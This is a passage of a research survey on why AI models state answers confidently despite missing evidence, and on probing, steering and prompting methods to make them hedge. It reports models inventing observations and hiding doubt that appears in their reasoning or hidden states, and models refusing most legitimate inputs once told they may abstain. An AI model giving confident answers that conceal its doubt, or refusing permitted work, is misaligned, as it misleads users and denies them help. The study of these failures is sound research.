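A model that always gives in would fail the first two cases, and one that never revises its reply would fail the last two. Running the same cases with a muffled word and a clearer repetition would extend the test to sound.

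## Why models do not voice the doubt they register

A chatbot that names the spice on an unreadable label may have failed to detect that the label was unreadable, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. Better vision would help in the first case, while the second may need only a different prompt or different training.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of text models, found that they hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so their hedges separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question left out whom or what it was about, only 5.7 percent of answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. It is hard to tell from replies alone whether a model failed to register doubt or registered it but did not voice it, so several research teams have looked for doubt in models' internal states.

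### What TRAPSBench found

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono and colleagues, August 2026), the most detailed search, used video. It tested 16 models from five families on 1,404 simulated pairs, in which a wall, an early stop or an impossible question makes the outcome unknowable. Its PECS score multiplies accuracy by the difference between correct and false abstention rates, so a perfect model would score 1.

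The standard prompt presented the model as part of a robot's control system and asked for a final answer, without mentioning abstention. The best score with this prompt was 0.292, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another prompt added a sentence telling models to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The best score with this hint was 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reduced reasoning budget. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of questions on which each abstained and its scores.

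| Model | Unanswerable, no hint | Unanswerable, hint | Answerable, no hint | Answerable, hint | PECS, no hint | PECS, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 30 | 86 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 | 64 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38 | 66 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 39 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.142 | 0.155 |
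| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 76 | 2.8 | 25.6 | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35 | 46 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 0.079 | 0.101 |

The hint changed the larger models' accuracy by no more than about two points. These models could evidently recognize many of the unanswerable questions but hadn't abstained on them without the hint. The three small models at the bottom of the table gained much less. Gemma abstained far more often with the hint, including on a quarter of the questions it should have answered. A hint can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to recognize which questions are unanswerable.

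The low scores without the hint may be partly due to the standard prompt, which emphasizes efficiency and calls for a final answer. This arguably encourages models to give their best guess, so the same models might abstain more often in an ordinary chat.

Models were better at rejecting impossible questions than at noticing gaps in a video, typically by a factor of about four, according to Pramono and colleagues. Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly refused to give the weight of the colour red, but it predicted where a ball would land from a video that stopped too early. A model can reject the question about red without watching anything, so such questions mainly test its grasp of language.

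The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from the original videos, which the team later corrected. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 0.4 percent of the original videos that stopped too early, but on 12.4 percent of the corrected ones. For the wall scenes, the team reran both halves of the comparison, and the median ratio across the 16 models is about 3.3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash noticed hidden outcomes slightly more often than bad questions.

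The models also detected that an outcome was hidden much more readily in some scenes than in others. In the original wall scenes, they abstained on 27 percent of questions about scenes with a conspicuous obstacle, such as a tunnel that two balls enter, and on 5 percent of questions about the rest. No model abstained when asked whether a block would slide off a surface.

### What reasoning did to abstention

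Reasoning helped some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49 percent of unanswerable questions when it reasoned first and 34 percent when it didn't. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 29 percent, compared with 38 percent for the Instruct version. The two Qwen3-VL versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. GPT-5 showed no steady trend. It abstained on 12 percent with reasoning off, 9 percent at medium effort and 10 percent at high effort, while GPT-5 Pro abstained on 18 percent.

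Pramono and colleagues had a language model classify about 100 failures from each of six models. It found invented observations in 87 to 99 percent of each model's failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave exact times for an object's collision with a wall and its rebound, though none of the motion was visible in the video.

In 17 to 24 percent of their failures, the reasoning models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had the highest share. In at least three-quarters of the failures, even the reasoning contained no doubt. If the models registered doubt in those cases, it could be found only in their internal states.

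### Finding the signal with a linear probe

Like the speech probe of Nesterenko and colleagues, a linear probe reads a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. It multiplies each number in one hidden state, h, by a weight and adds up the results:

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The weights, w, and the constant, b, come from training on labelled examples. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

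Pramono and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on both halves of every pair, saved its hidden states at 37 layers, and trained probes on those states to separate unanswerable items from answerable ones. Within a single set of videos, a probe separated them perfectly from layer 1. This proves little, because a scene with a wall looks different from one without.

They therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. In the most successful test, a probe trained on wall videos identified impossible questions about falling balls and dice with an AUROC of 0.91. The two questions in each ball or dice pair use the same video, so the probe couldn't have relied on seeing a wall. The least successful combination of training and test sets reached 0.57.

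The probe might still have been detecting that the model was about to abstain. To rule this out, the team repeated the tests using only the unanswerable items that the model had answered and their answerable partners. The average AUROC for each type of transfer fell by no more than 0.03. Hidden states therefore differed between answerable and unanswerable items even when the reply showed no doubt.

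The figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramono and colleagues used the test results themselves to choose the best of the 37 layers for each combination. For two of Qwen's twelve combinations, the best was layer 2, where the model has done little processing, so part of the signal may be superficial. A simpler classifier at one fixed layer caught 89 percent of outcomes hidden behind a wall, but only 34 percent of those hidden at a tunnel exit and 7 percent of those with tumbling dice. The internal signal may be faint when the gap in the evidence is hard to see.

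A probe shows that hidden states contain enough information to separate the two kinds of item, but not that the model uses this information. A probe could probably also learn to tell whether a photo is upright or sideways, even if orientation never affected the model's replies.

### Testing cause and effect by steering

Steering tests whether a signal can affect the reply. Pramono and colleagues averaged the hidden states at one layer over unanswerable items, did the same for answerable items, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction, v. While the model processed new items and wrote its replies, they changed each hidden state at that layer:

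new h = h + αv.

With α at 10, they added the direction on answerable items to see whether the model would start abstaining, and subtracted it on unanswerable items to see whether the model would stop. They tested each direction on a different set of questions from the one used to derive it. The table shows abstention rates before and after steering, averaged over eight combinations.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
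|---|---|---|---|
| Direction added, no hint | 0 → 1 | 3 → 17 | 13 → 50 |
| Direction added, hint | 11 → 54 | 25 → 39 | 16 → 50 |
| Direction subtracted, no hint | 10 → 4 | 47 → 40 | 41 → 35 |
| Direction subtracted, hint | 67 → 32 | 78 → 70 | 52 → 34 |

Steering worked in all three families, but the hint affected them differently. Without the hint, Qwen almost never abstained on answerable questions, however strongly the researchers steered it, but with the hint the same steering made it abstain on about half of them. Pramono and colleagues compare this to a gate that stops the signal from reaching the output. Gemma had a partial gate and LLaVA had none. LLaVA still had the lowest score of the three, so a gate can't be the general reason models fail to abstain.

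The effect of steering depends on the direction of the push as well as its strength. On answerable wall scenes, pushing Qwen along a direction derived from impossible questions about such scenes raised abstention from 0 to 48 percent, while an equally strong push along a direction derived from the early-stopped videos raised it to only 2 percent. The two directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that Qwen has no single signal for missing evidence. This pattern was weaker in LLaVA. *Dr. No* reached a similar conclusion about pictures by steering an older LLaVA model. Its method worked well when a question didn't fit the picture, but less well when the right answer was missing from the options.

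Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that changing the hidden states changes behaviour. Steering doesn't show that a model relies on the same direction when it abstains unprompted, although subtracting the direction did suppress some ordinary abstentions. The direction might also encode a general tendency to refuse. Pramono and colleagues point out that the direction transfers between hidden outcomes and impossible questions, but a direction that encoded a general tendency to refuse would transfer too.

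Steering didn't improve the models' judgment either. Every additional abstention on an answerable question was a mistake. A useful intervention would have to raise abstention on unanswerable questions more than on answerable ones, and these experiments didn't test that.

### Asking the model outright

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found a comparable gap with ordinary photographs. Most of its unanswerable questions are about details that are too small, hidden or outside the frame. Eight open and three commercial models took a 300-question test in two ways, either answering each question normally or only judging whether the picture allowed an answer. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question they handled correctly.

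| Models | Unanswerable, answering normally | Unanswerable, judging | Answerable, answering normally | Answerable, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 11.4 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Commercial | 16.3 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 68.4 |

When answering normally, the commercial models abstained on about one unanswerable question in six, but they recognised nearly all of them when asked outright. Much of this improvement came from a greater tendency to reject any question, since they also rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. The share of correct decisions therefore rose much less than the first two columns suggest, from 57 to 82 percent for the commercial models and from 56 to 78 percent for the open ones.

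He and Chen also compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B under the two prompts. Under the judging prompt, they found a direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92. When they applied the same direction to hidden states from normal answering, the AUROC was 0.90. The model therefore carried similar information about the picture whether or not the prompt asked for a judgment.

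Text models show the same pattern. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identifies a direction in the models' activations for unanswerable questions, and adding it made the models abstain. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), probes for whether a question was answerable grew more accurate as the models reasoned, and most exceeded 80 percent accuracy by the end, even though the models often failed to abstain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence separated them at close to chance.

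### How confidence numbers become inflated

If a model's hidden states contain some doubt, something must keep it out of the reply. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause in two small text models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its preference for high ratings before it wrote the number:

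preference = average raw score of high ratings − average raw score of low ratings.

The high ratings ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. A raw score is the value a model gives a token before converting it into a probability.

The researchers then took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, and measured its preference for high ratings again. They used the cases where this preference fell sharply to estimate which connections inside the model had carried the inflated confidence. A set of 3,000 connections, less than 1 percent of the total, reproduced more than 85 percent of the effect, and removing the set eliminated about three-quarters of the preference. Most of the important parts were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

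These parts hardly responded to whether an answer was correct. In one example, the model had called a politician an "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced such wrong answers with the right one ("politician"), a paraphrase of it, another wrong occupation ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across Qwen's answers, the preference for high ratings fell by an average of 8.5 points with the right answer, 7.7 with another plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase. The model's confidence depended more on whether the answer was its own.

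This mechanism doesn't explain all stated confidence. The researchers had selected cases in which the right answer lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important parts for those cases included none of the original ten.

Steering the ten parts linked to inflated confidence cut ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. This confirms that the parts affect the models' confidence numbers. But lowering every confidence number would also reduce ECE in models this overconfident, so the result doesn't show that they became better at identifying their mistakes.

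A model's confidence number seems to draw on information from when it wrote the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that text models mostly compute their confidence while answering, then store it and retrieve it when asked. The stored information also includes more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An inflated number could therefore start from useful information and then be pushed up by other parts of the model, though neither study tested this combination.

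### Verbal uncertainty as a separate feature

Most users see a model's words but not its confidence numbers. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a text model's hidden states can control how uncertain the model sounds. They tested Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on three sets of trivia questions. To find the direction at each layer, they had a language model score how much doubt each reply expressed, then subtracted the average hidden state for the most confidently worded replies from the average for the most doubtful ones. Adding this direction made replies sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from one set of questions also worked on the other two.

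Pramono and colleagues built their direction from differences in the evidence, whereas Ji and colleagues built theirs from differences in wording. A model could have both directions but connect them poorly, in which case it would detect a gap in the evidence but still sound sure. Ji and colleagues found signs of this in Llama. The correlation between the doubt in its wording and its semantic entropy was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third.

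The lowest figure exaggerates the mismatch because Llama declined to answer 43 percent of the questions in that set. Consistent refusals express great doubt but have low semantic entropy, and Ji and colleagues treat such cases as an artefact of the measure. The remaining mismatch is a problem because many wrong answers had high semantic entropy but were worded confidently.

They then strengthened the direction whenever semantic entropy was higher than the doubt expressed in the wording. On one set of questions, confident wrong answers fell from 40 to 26 percent of all replies. Random directions of similar strength reduced them only to 35 percent, so most of the effect came from this particular direction. The test covered only short answers to factual questions, and it doesn't show whether the same direction controls phrases such as "the label is in shadow".

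### Why training favours a confident answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess instead of admitting doubt because of how developers train and test them. Like a student in an exam where a blank answer earns no marks, a model scores better by guessing, even if it detects its own uncertainty perfectly.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate tests for made-up answers won't be enough while the tests that dominate leaderboards reward guessing, so they want to change how those tests are scored.

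Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a confident tone, the chatbot learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models by giving them the same reply with a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model favoured the high score, some much more strongly than others. Language models trained on such preferences also overstated their confidence on all five sets of questions in the study.

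Together, these incentives could explain both missing and misplaced hedges. Training that punishes doubt makes hedges rare, and scoring that ignores hedges gives a model little chance to learn when to use them. After OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, the model invented far fewer answers about missing charts, which fits this account. Pramono and colleagues suspect that rewards for fluent, committed reasoning also explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL overrides its own doubts.

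However, the direct evidence on reward models comes from text. Exam scoring alone also can't explain why GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash behave so differently. A better test would follow one video model through its training and measure its internal signal of doubt and its abstentions at each stage. If the signal stayed the same while abstentions fell, the incentive explanation would be much stronger.

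### Is the fault in expression or perception?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression, not perception. Their scores support this for large models that receive no hint. Gemini 3.1 Pro with less reasoning scored 0.197, and it lost far more by failing to abstain than by answering answerable questions wrongly. It would have scored about 0.72 if it had abstained perfectly and kept its accuracy of 72 percent, but only about 0.28 if it had been right every time it answered an answerable question and abstained no better.

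But once the hint allowed the model to abstain, its mistakes on answerable videos lowered its score at least as much as its remaining failures to abstain. Perfect abstention would have raised the score from 0.568 to about 0.71, and perfect answers to about 0.77.

Some of those mistakes are clearly perceptual. When models had to name the colour on top of a die that had visibly come to rest, they were right 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing among six colours. When the video stopped before the die settled, they abstained only 6 percent of the time. If a model can't read a die that has settled, it has little basis for noticing that a video ends before the answer is visible.

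Probes can also succeed by picking up on something other than a judgment about evidence. He and Chen checked older tests for such shortcuts. In MM-UPD, a classifier given only the question and its options told answerable from unanswerable items 90 percent of the time. In TUBench, which makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, a classifier given only the image was right more than 99 percent of the time on one group of questions.

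He and Chen removed questions with obvious shortcuts from their test, but a classifier trained on their photographs still transferred poorly. The classifier used the scores that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave to possible first tokens. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on similar photographs but only 0.57 and 0.56 on two other sets of unanswerable questions. The model may represent different gaps in the evidence in different ways, or the classifier may have learned features of that test. Either way, a developer couldn't rely on such a classifier as a general detector of weak evidence.

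The simulated videos are also an easy case, as Pramono and colleagues acknowledge. The scenes are clean and the missing evidence is often obvious, whereas a phone camera adds blur, clutter and poor light. On Ferdous's darkest food photos, the model's internal confidence stayed high although its accuracy had collapsed, so it had little sign of doubt to express. That study measured token probabilities, and a probe might have found more doubt. For sound, Nesterenko and colleagues' probe predicted invented answers fairly well, but they didn't test it on answerable questions.

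All the probing and steering studies used open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of commercial ones. The developer of a commercial chatbot can instead run matched pairs with and without permission to abstain. If permission makes the chatbot abstain on the unreadable labels and still read the legible ones, the problem is mainly that it doesn't voice its doubt. If it keeps naming spices it can't see, or starts refusing legible labels too, it probably can't tell legible labels from unreadable ones, and the developer should first check the resolution and the frames that reach the model.

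## Improving hedges without retraining

Developers who use a model through a commercial service usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, ask the same question several times, correct the model's confidence scores or check the recording before the model answers. The easiest change is adding one sentence to the prompt, while the most demanding ones require about 20 runs of the model per question or hundreds of labelled examples.

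### Permission to abstain

Adding a sentence to the prompt that lets the model decline to answer requires no access to the model's internals and adds almost nothing to the cost of a reply. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested this on GPT-4o mini and five open models. The models sorted 1,000 photos into ten categories, such as cats and cars, as the researchers added more and more noise. With a plain prompt, accuracy fell sharply. When the prompt told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, they did so more often as the noise increased, and they were right much more often about the photos they did classify.

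The instruction caused few needless refusals on ordinary photos. A second test used 1,800 photos that fitted the ten categories and 1,200 that didn't. GPT-4o mini rejected 97 percent of the photos that didn't fit and about 2 percent of those that did.

Wang and Nalisnick also let the models abstain when classifying the shapes of 5,000 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers had already labelled the images. The models were least accurate where the volunteers disagreed most, but they seldom abstained on these ambiguous images, so the option improved accuracy only slightly.

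Wang and Nalisnick blame a lack of specialist knowledge. To detect that a picture is ambiguous, a model needs information about the possible answers and what distinguishes them. Noise in a photo of a cat hides features that the model has learned to detect. A galaxy image can be free of noise and still leave open whether faint spiral arms are present, and a model that has never learned to detect spiral arms won't detect the ambiguity. Similarly, a model that links yellow powder only with turmeric would not hedge about an unlabelled jar of it, although a cook who knows that mustard powder looks similar would.

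Developers can look for this problem without labelled data. Wang and Nalisnick had the models write 20 captions for each picture, converted the captions to vectors and computed

caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of captions.

In ordinary photos, captions became more varied as noise increased, and the photos that models rejected had more varied captions than those they accepted. For galaxies, caption variety stayed about the same however much the volunteers disagreed. If a model's captions for a new kind of material are no more varied for unclear examples than for clear ones, allowing it to abstain will probably not help with that material.

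Permission can also cause severe over-refusal. In another test, models had to label heart recordings (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject random line drawings. GPT-4o mini rejected every drawing, but its published precision of 0.36 implies that it also rejected about 89 percent of the genuine ECGs. For Qwen2.5, the figure was about 5 percent with 7 billion parameters and 76 percent with 72 billion, so using a larger model does not guarantee fewer wrong refusals. Some of these refusals may have reflected uncertainty about the diagnosis, because the prompt also allowed "unknown" for signals the model couldn't classify.

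One small model also refused too often after the hint in TRAPSBench, and Qwen2-Audio did so after the abstention instruction on synthetic speech. A developer should therefore test the instruction on both halves of matched pairs, and in several wordings, since the behaviour of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 depended on the phrasing.

### Changing the question to expose consistent mistakes

Semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats every time. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, tried to catch them by changing the input as well as repeating the question. Some changes should leave the answer alone, such as rewording the question, turning the picture grey or adding mild noise. Others should change the answer, such as asking whether the cat is to the right of the car instead of the left. The method needs only the model's answers:

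uncertainty = −ln(share of equivalent inputs that get the same answer) − ln(share of altered inputs that get a different answer).

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked if the cat is to the left of the car. It answers "yes" for all ten equivalent inputs, so the first term is 0. But it also answers "yes" to eight of ten reversed questions, so the second term is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The model evidently tends to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows, and repeating the original question ten times would not have revealed this.

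The table shows the average AUROC for five vision models on two tests of object location, and for three audio systems on three tests of sounds.

| Test | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | FESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in pictures (BLINK) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Positions in pictures (VSR) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Order of sounds | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Duration of sounds | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
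| Number of sounds | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The gains are large, but the tests were small. VSR had 100 questions, and Qwen2.5-VL got 95 percent of them right, so its AUROC of 0.92 depends on five mistakes. Still, FESTA beat every other method for all five vision models on both tests. On the audio tests, it beat every other method for every system, except for a tie with stated confidence for Qwen2-Audio on the duration of sounds.

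Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 16 extra requests per question were enough for pictures and 20 for sound, which is too slow for most live conversations. FESTA also needs a question with a natural opposite, such as "Is the jar to the left of the kettle?", so it can't be used on "What does the label say?" If a model handles reversed questions badly, FESTA will mark its correct answers as doubtful. Developers should check for this by first running FESTA on clear recordings, where the problem shows up as high uncertainty. Mild blur may also stop being harmless when the label is already barely legible.

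### Combining varied answers with internal confidence

UMPIRE, a method from Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, leaves the input unchanged and draws more information from each sampled answer. It combines how much the answers differ in meaning with how improbable the model found them:

uncertainty = (1 / 2k) × ln det(S) + α × average of (1 − p).

Here k is the number of answers, p is the probability that the model gave to each answer, and α sets the balance between the two parts. S is a grid of similarities between the answers, which the method computes from the model's own vectors. Its determinant, det(S), is near 0 when answers mean nearly the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common. For two answers, it is 1 minus the square of their similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a first term of about −0.42, while a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96 and a first term of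 about −0.01. (The full formula adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable.)

Lau and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on images, Phi-4-Multimodal on speech and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on video. To compute ECE, they used a few unlabelled questions to rescale each score to a range of 0 to 1.

| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, UMPIRE | ECE, semantic entropy | ECE, UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
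| Images, average of five tests | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Speech (SLUE) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Speech (Spoken-SQuAD) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Video (Video-MME) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

UMPIRE was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers on video but barely better on speech. Much of its large calibration advantage comes from the rescaling. When Lau and colleagues fitted the scale using labelled answers from a fifth of the image questions, UMPIRE's ECE fell to 0.029, compared with 0.036 for the best alternative. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers would therefore see a smaller advantage than the one in the table.

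UMPIRE's practical advantage is speed. Five answers were enough for a good result, and two gave an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of image questions, compared with 0.63 for the best method that used a single answer. Combining the answers took less than a millisecond. UMPIRE needs the model's vectors and probabilities, but for a closed model, a small open model can supply them instead. When LLaVA did this for GPT-4o, UMPIRE was a better guide to whether GPT-4o's answers were correct than GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

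Lau and colleagues acknowledge that UMPIRE can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time with high probability. To see how common this is, a developer can manually check the most confident answers on a labelled set. Ranking answers well by uncertainty may also not be enough to make a weak model useful. When Lau and colleagues removed the least certain answers step by step on the video test, the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged only 21 percent across the steps.

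### Letting several answers vote

Sampling repeated answers can also improve the reply itself. Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard (2026) tested this in *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about sounds, speech and music. They sampled up to 16 replies from each of four audio models, including two versions of Qwen3-Omni, and ranked the replies by the average log-probability of their tokens. The most successful method was Borda voting, which gives more weight to higher-ranked replies.

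With five replies and the simplest weights, the votes count 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least confident. Suppose the two most confident replies are "dog" and the other three are "fox". An ordinary majority vote picks "fox", but Borda voting picks "dog" by 9 points to 6, with a confidence of 9/15, or 60 percent.

Going from 3 to 16 replies raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with Borda voting and 2.8 with a majority vote, and both cut ECE by nearly 8 points. Most of the gain came from the first eight replies. Choosing the most confident reply raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the models' internal confidence worked better as a weight than as the sole basis for choosing. Olvera and colleagues tuned the weights by trying many values and don't mention using separate questions to do it, so Borda's small lead over a majority vote may be slightly overstated. Qwen2-Audio gained little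 from the weighting.

The method fails when most replies share the same mistake. Even when at least three-quarters of the 16 replies agreed, the most common answer was right only about 67 percent of the time. That fell to about 43 percent when between half and three-quarters agreed, and to 32 percent when fewer than half did.

### Answer lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. It needs a set of labelled questions and a score for every possible answer, so it suits multiple-choice questions best.

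Suppose a developer has 19 photos of jars with known contents. For each photo, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct spice, then sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent guarantee, the cut-off is the 18th result, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that result is 0.75, every spice with a probability of at least 0.25 goes on the list.

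| Photo | Cumin | Coriander | Turmeric | Pepper | Cloves | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible label | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Cumin |
| Label in shadow | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Cumin, coriander |
| Label unreadable | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Empty |

A list of two is easy to turn into a hedge, such as "It's probably cumin, but it could be coriander." The 90 percent guarantee applies on average over jars like those in the labelled set, not to each spice or to this particular jar.

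*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 18 vision models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The lists mostly met the 90 percent target, with small shortfalls, but they were often too long to help. With the scoring rule used in the jar example, GPT-4o mini's lists averaged 8.0 options on MMMU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and 1.8 on school science questions.

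Azad and colleagues conclude from larger models' shorter lists that these models "know better what they don't know." Accuracy alone could explain much of the difference in length. InternVL3-8B got 90.4 percent of the science questions right, so it could meet the target by listing only its first choice. Its lists did average 1.0 options, so their length can't show which answers to doubt.

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so Azad and colleagues also asked models to state a likelihood for each option. On GPT-4o mini, these numbers had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true probabilities. The guarantee holds with any score, and a poor score mainly makes the lists longer. The published list lengths for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 under this method are identical on all six tests, even though the number of options differs between tests, which suggests an error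 in the table.

### What happens to the guarantee when the picture gets worse

The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. A developer whose labelled examples show jars in daylight loses the guarantee when users film at night. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) set the cut-off on clean pictures and then added noise. The share of lists containing the right answer fell from 87 percent with the mildest noise to 50 percent with the strongest. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) also set its cut-off on clean pictures and reports results for several kinds of damage.

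| Damage | Lists with the right answer (%) | Empty lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, level 3 | 84.1 | 6.3 |
| Brightness, level 5 | 74.6 | 10.3 |
| Out of focus, level 3 | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Low contrast, level 3 | 60.0 | 17.1 |
| Low contrast, level 5 | 5.3 | 75.7 |

An empty list is a useful warning that a chatbot can treat as a reason to abstain, but it doesn't catch every failure. At the worst contrast level, 24.3 percent of the lists were not empty, and only about one in five of those included the right answer.

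An acceptable average can also hide complete failure on some types of object. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set cut-offs on photographs and then tested three image-recognition models on sketches. About 86 percent of the models' lists of possible answers contained the right one, close to the 90 percent target. But for 10 to 12 percent of object types the rate was below 70 percent, and for the worst it was zero. Results on the photographs predicted almost nothing about which types would fail. For one model, raising the target to 99.9 percent lifted the worst type's rate only to 31 percent, with lists that averaged 453 of the 1,000 options.

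All three studies tested image classification rather than chatbots in conversation. For a chatbot, the safest approach is to collect labelled examples at each level of damage and set a separate cut-off for each level. This also requires a way to recognise how damaged an input is.

### Small add-ons that correct confidence

Adaptive Confidence Refinement leaves the main model unchanged and trains two small networks beside it. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, designed it for models that answer questions about videos with sound. One network estimates the chance that the answer is right, using the model's combined representation of picture, sound and question along with its scores for each answer. The other sets a weight, w, for how far to trust the model's own top probability:

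corrected confidence = w × top probability + (1 − w) × estimated chance of being right.

If the top probability is 0.95, the estimate is 0.30 and w is 0.4, the corrected confidence is 0.56. Training needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

The main test used questions about videos of musical performances, such as how many instruments are playing. The table shows the share of questions each of three models could answer with at most 5 percent of those answers wrong.

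| Model | Top probability | With the add-on | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | 41.5 | 43.1 | 81.4 |
| TSPM | 30.0 | 35.1 | 80.1 |
| ST-AVQA | 8.0 | 10.7 | 74.1 |

The add-on helped all three models, but they remained far from a perfect ranking. It improved calibration more, cutting TSPM's ECE from 4.6 to 1.5 percentage points. On a version of the test with rarer questions, QA-TIGER's ECE fell only from about 14 points to between 10 and 11. A developer would see this failure as a growing gap between corrected confidence and accuracy on new kinds of recording.

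Tran and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these results on the test questions themselves, although they report that cut-offs chosen beforehand gave similar error rates. The three models are specialised systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, so the method still needs testing on an omni model that gives free-form answers.

### Checking the recording before answering

Software can measure some faults in the video and sound before the model runs. Low average pixel brightness reveals a dark picture, and small differences between neighbouring pixels suggest blur. Software can also estimate how much louder the speech is than the background, count the frames being sent to the model, and measure the gaps between them. These checks take little computation, but there seems to be no published test of how much they improve an omni model's hedges.

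The cut-offs should be based on the model's accuracy, not on how bad the recording looks to a person. Qwen2-VL-2B named most of the dishes in Ferdous's darkened food photos at every level of darkening except the strongest, so refusing every dim picture would have blocked many correct answers.

A general quality check also does not take the question into account. It can flag a dark kitchen where the label is still legible, or pass a bright, sharp picture in which the label faces the wall. The check is therefore better used to choose between sets of confidence thresholds than to refuse an answer. When it finds a fault, the software can often get better evidence itself by sending more frames or a full-resolution crop of the label, and it needs to ask the user for help only if that fails.

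### Asking for a better view

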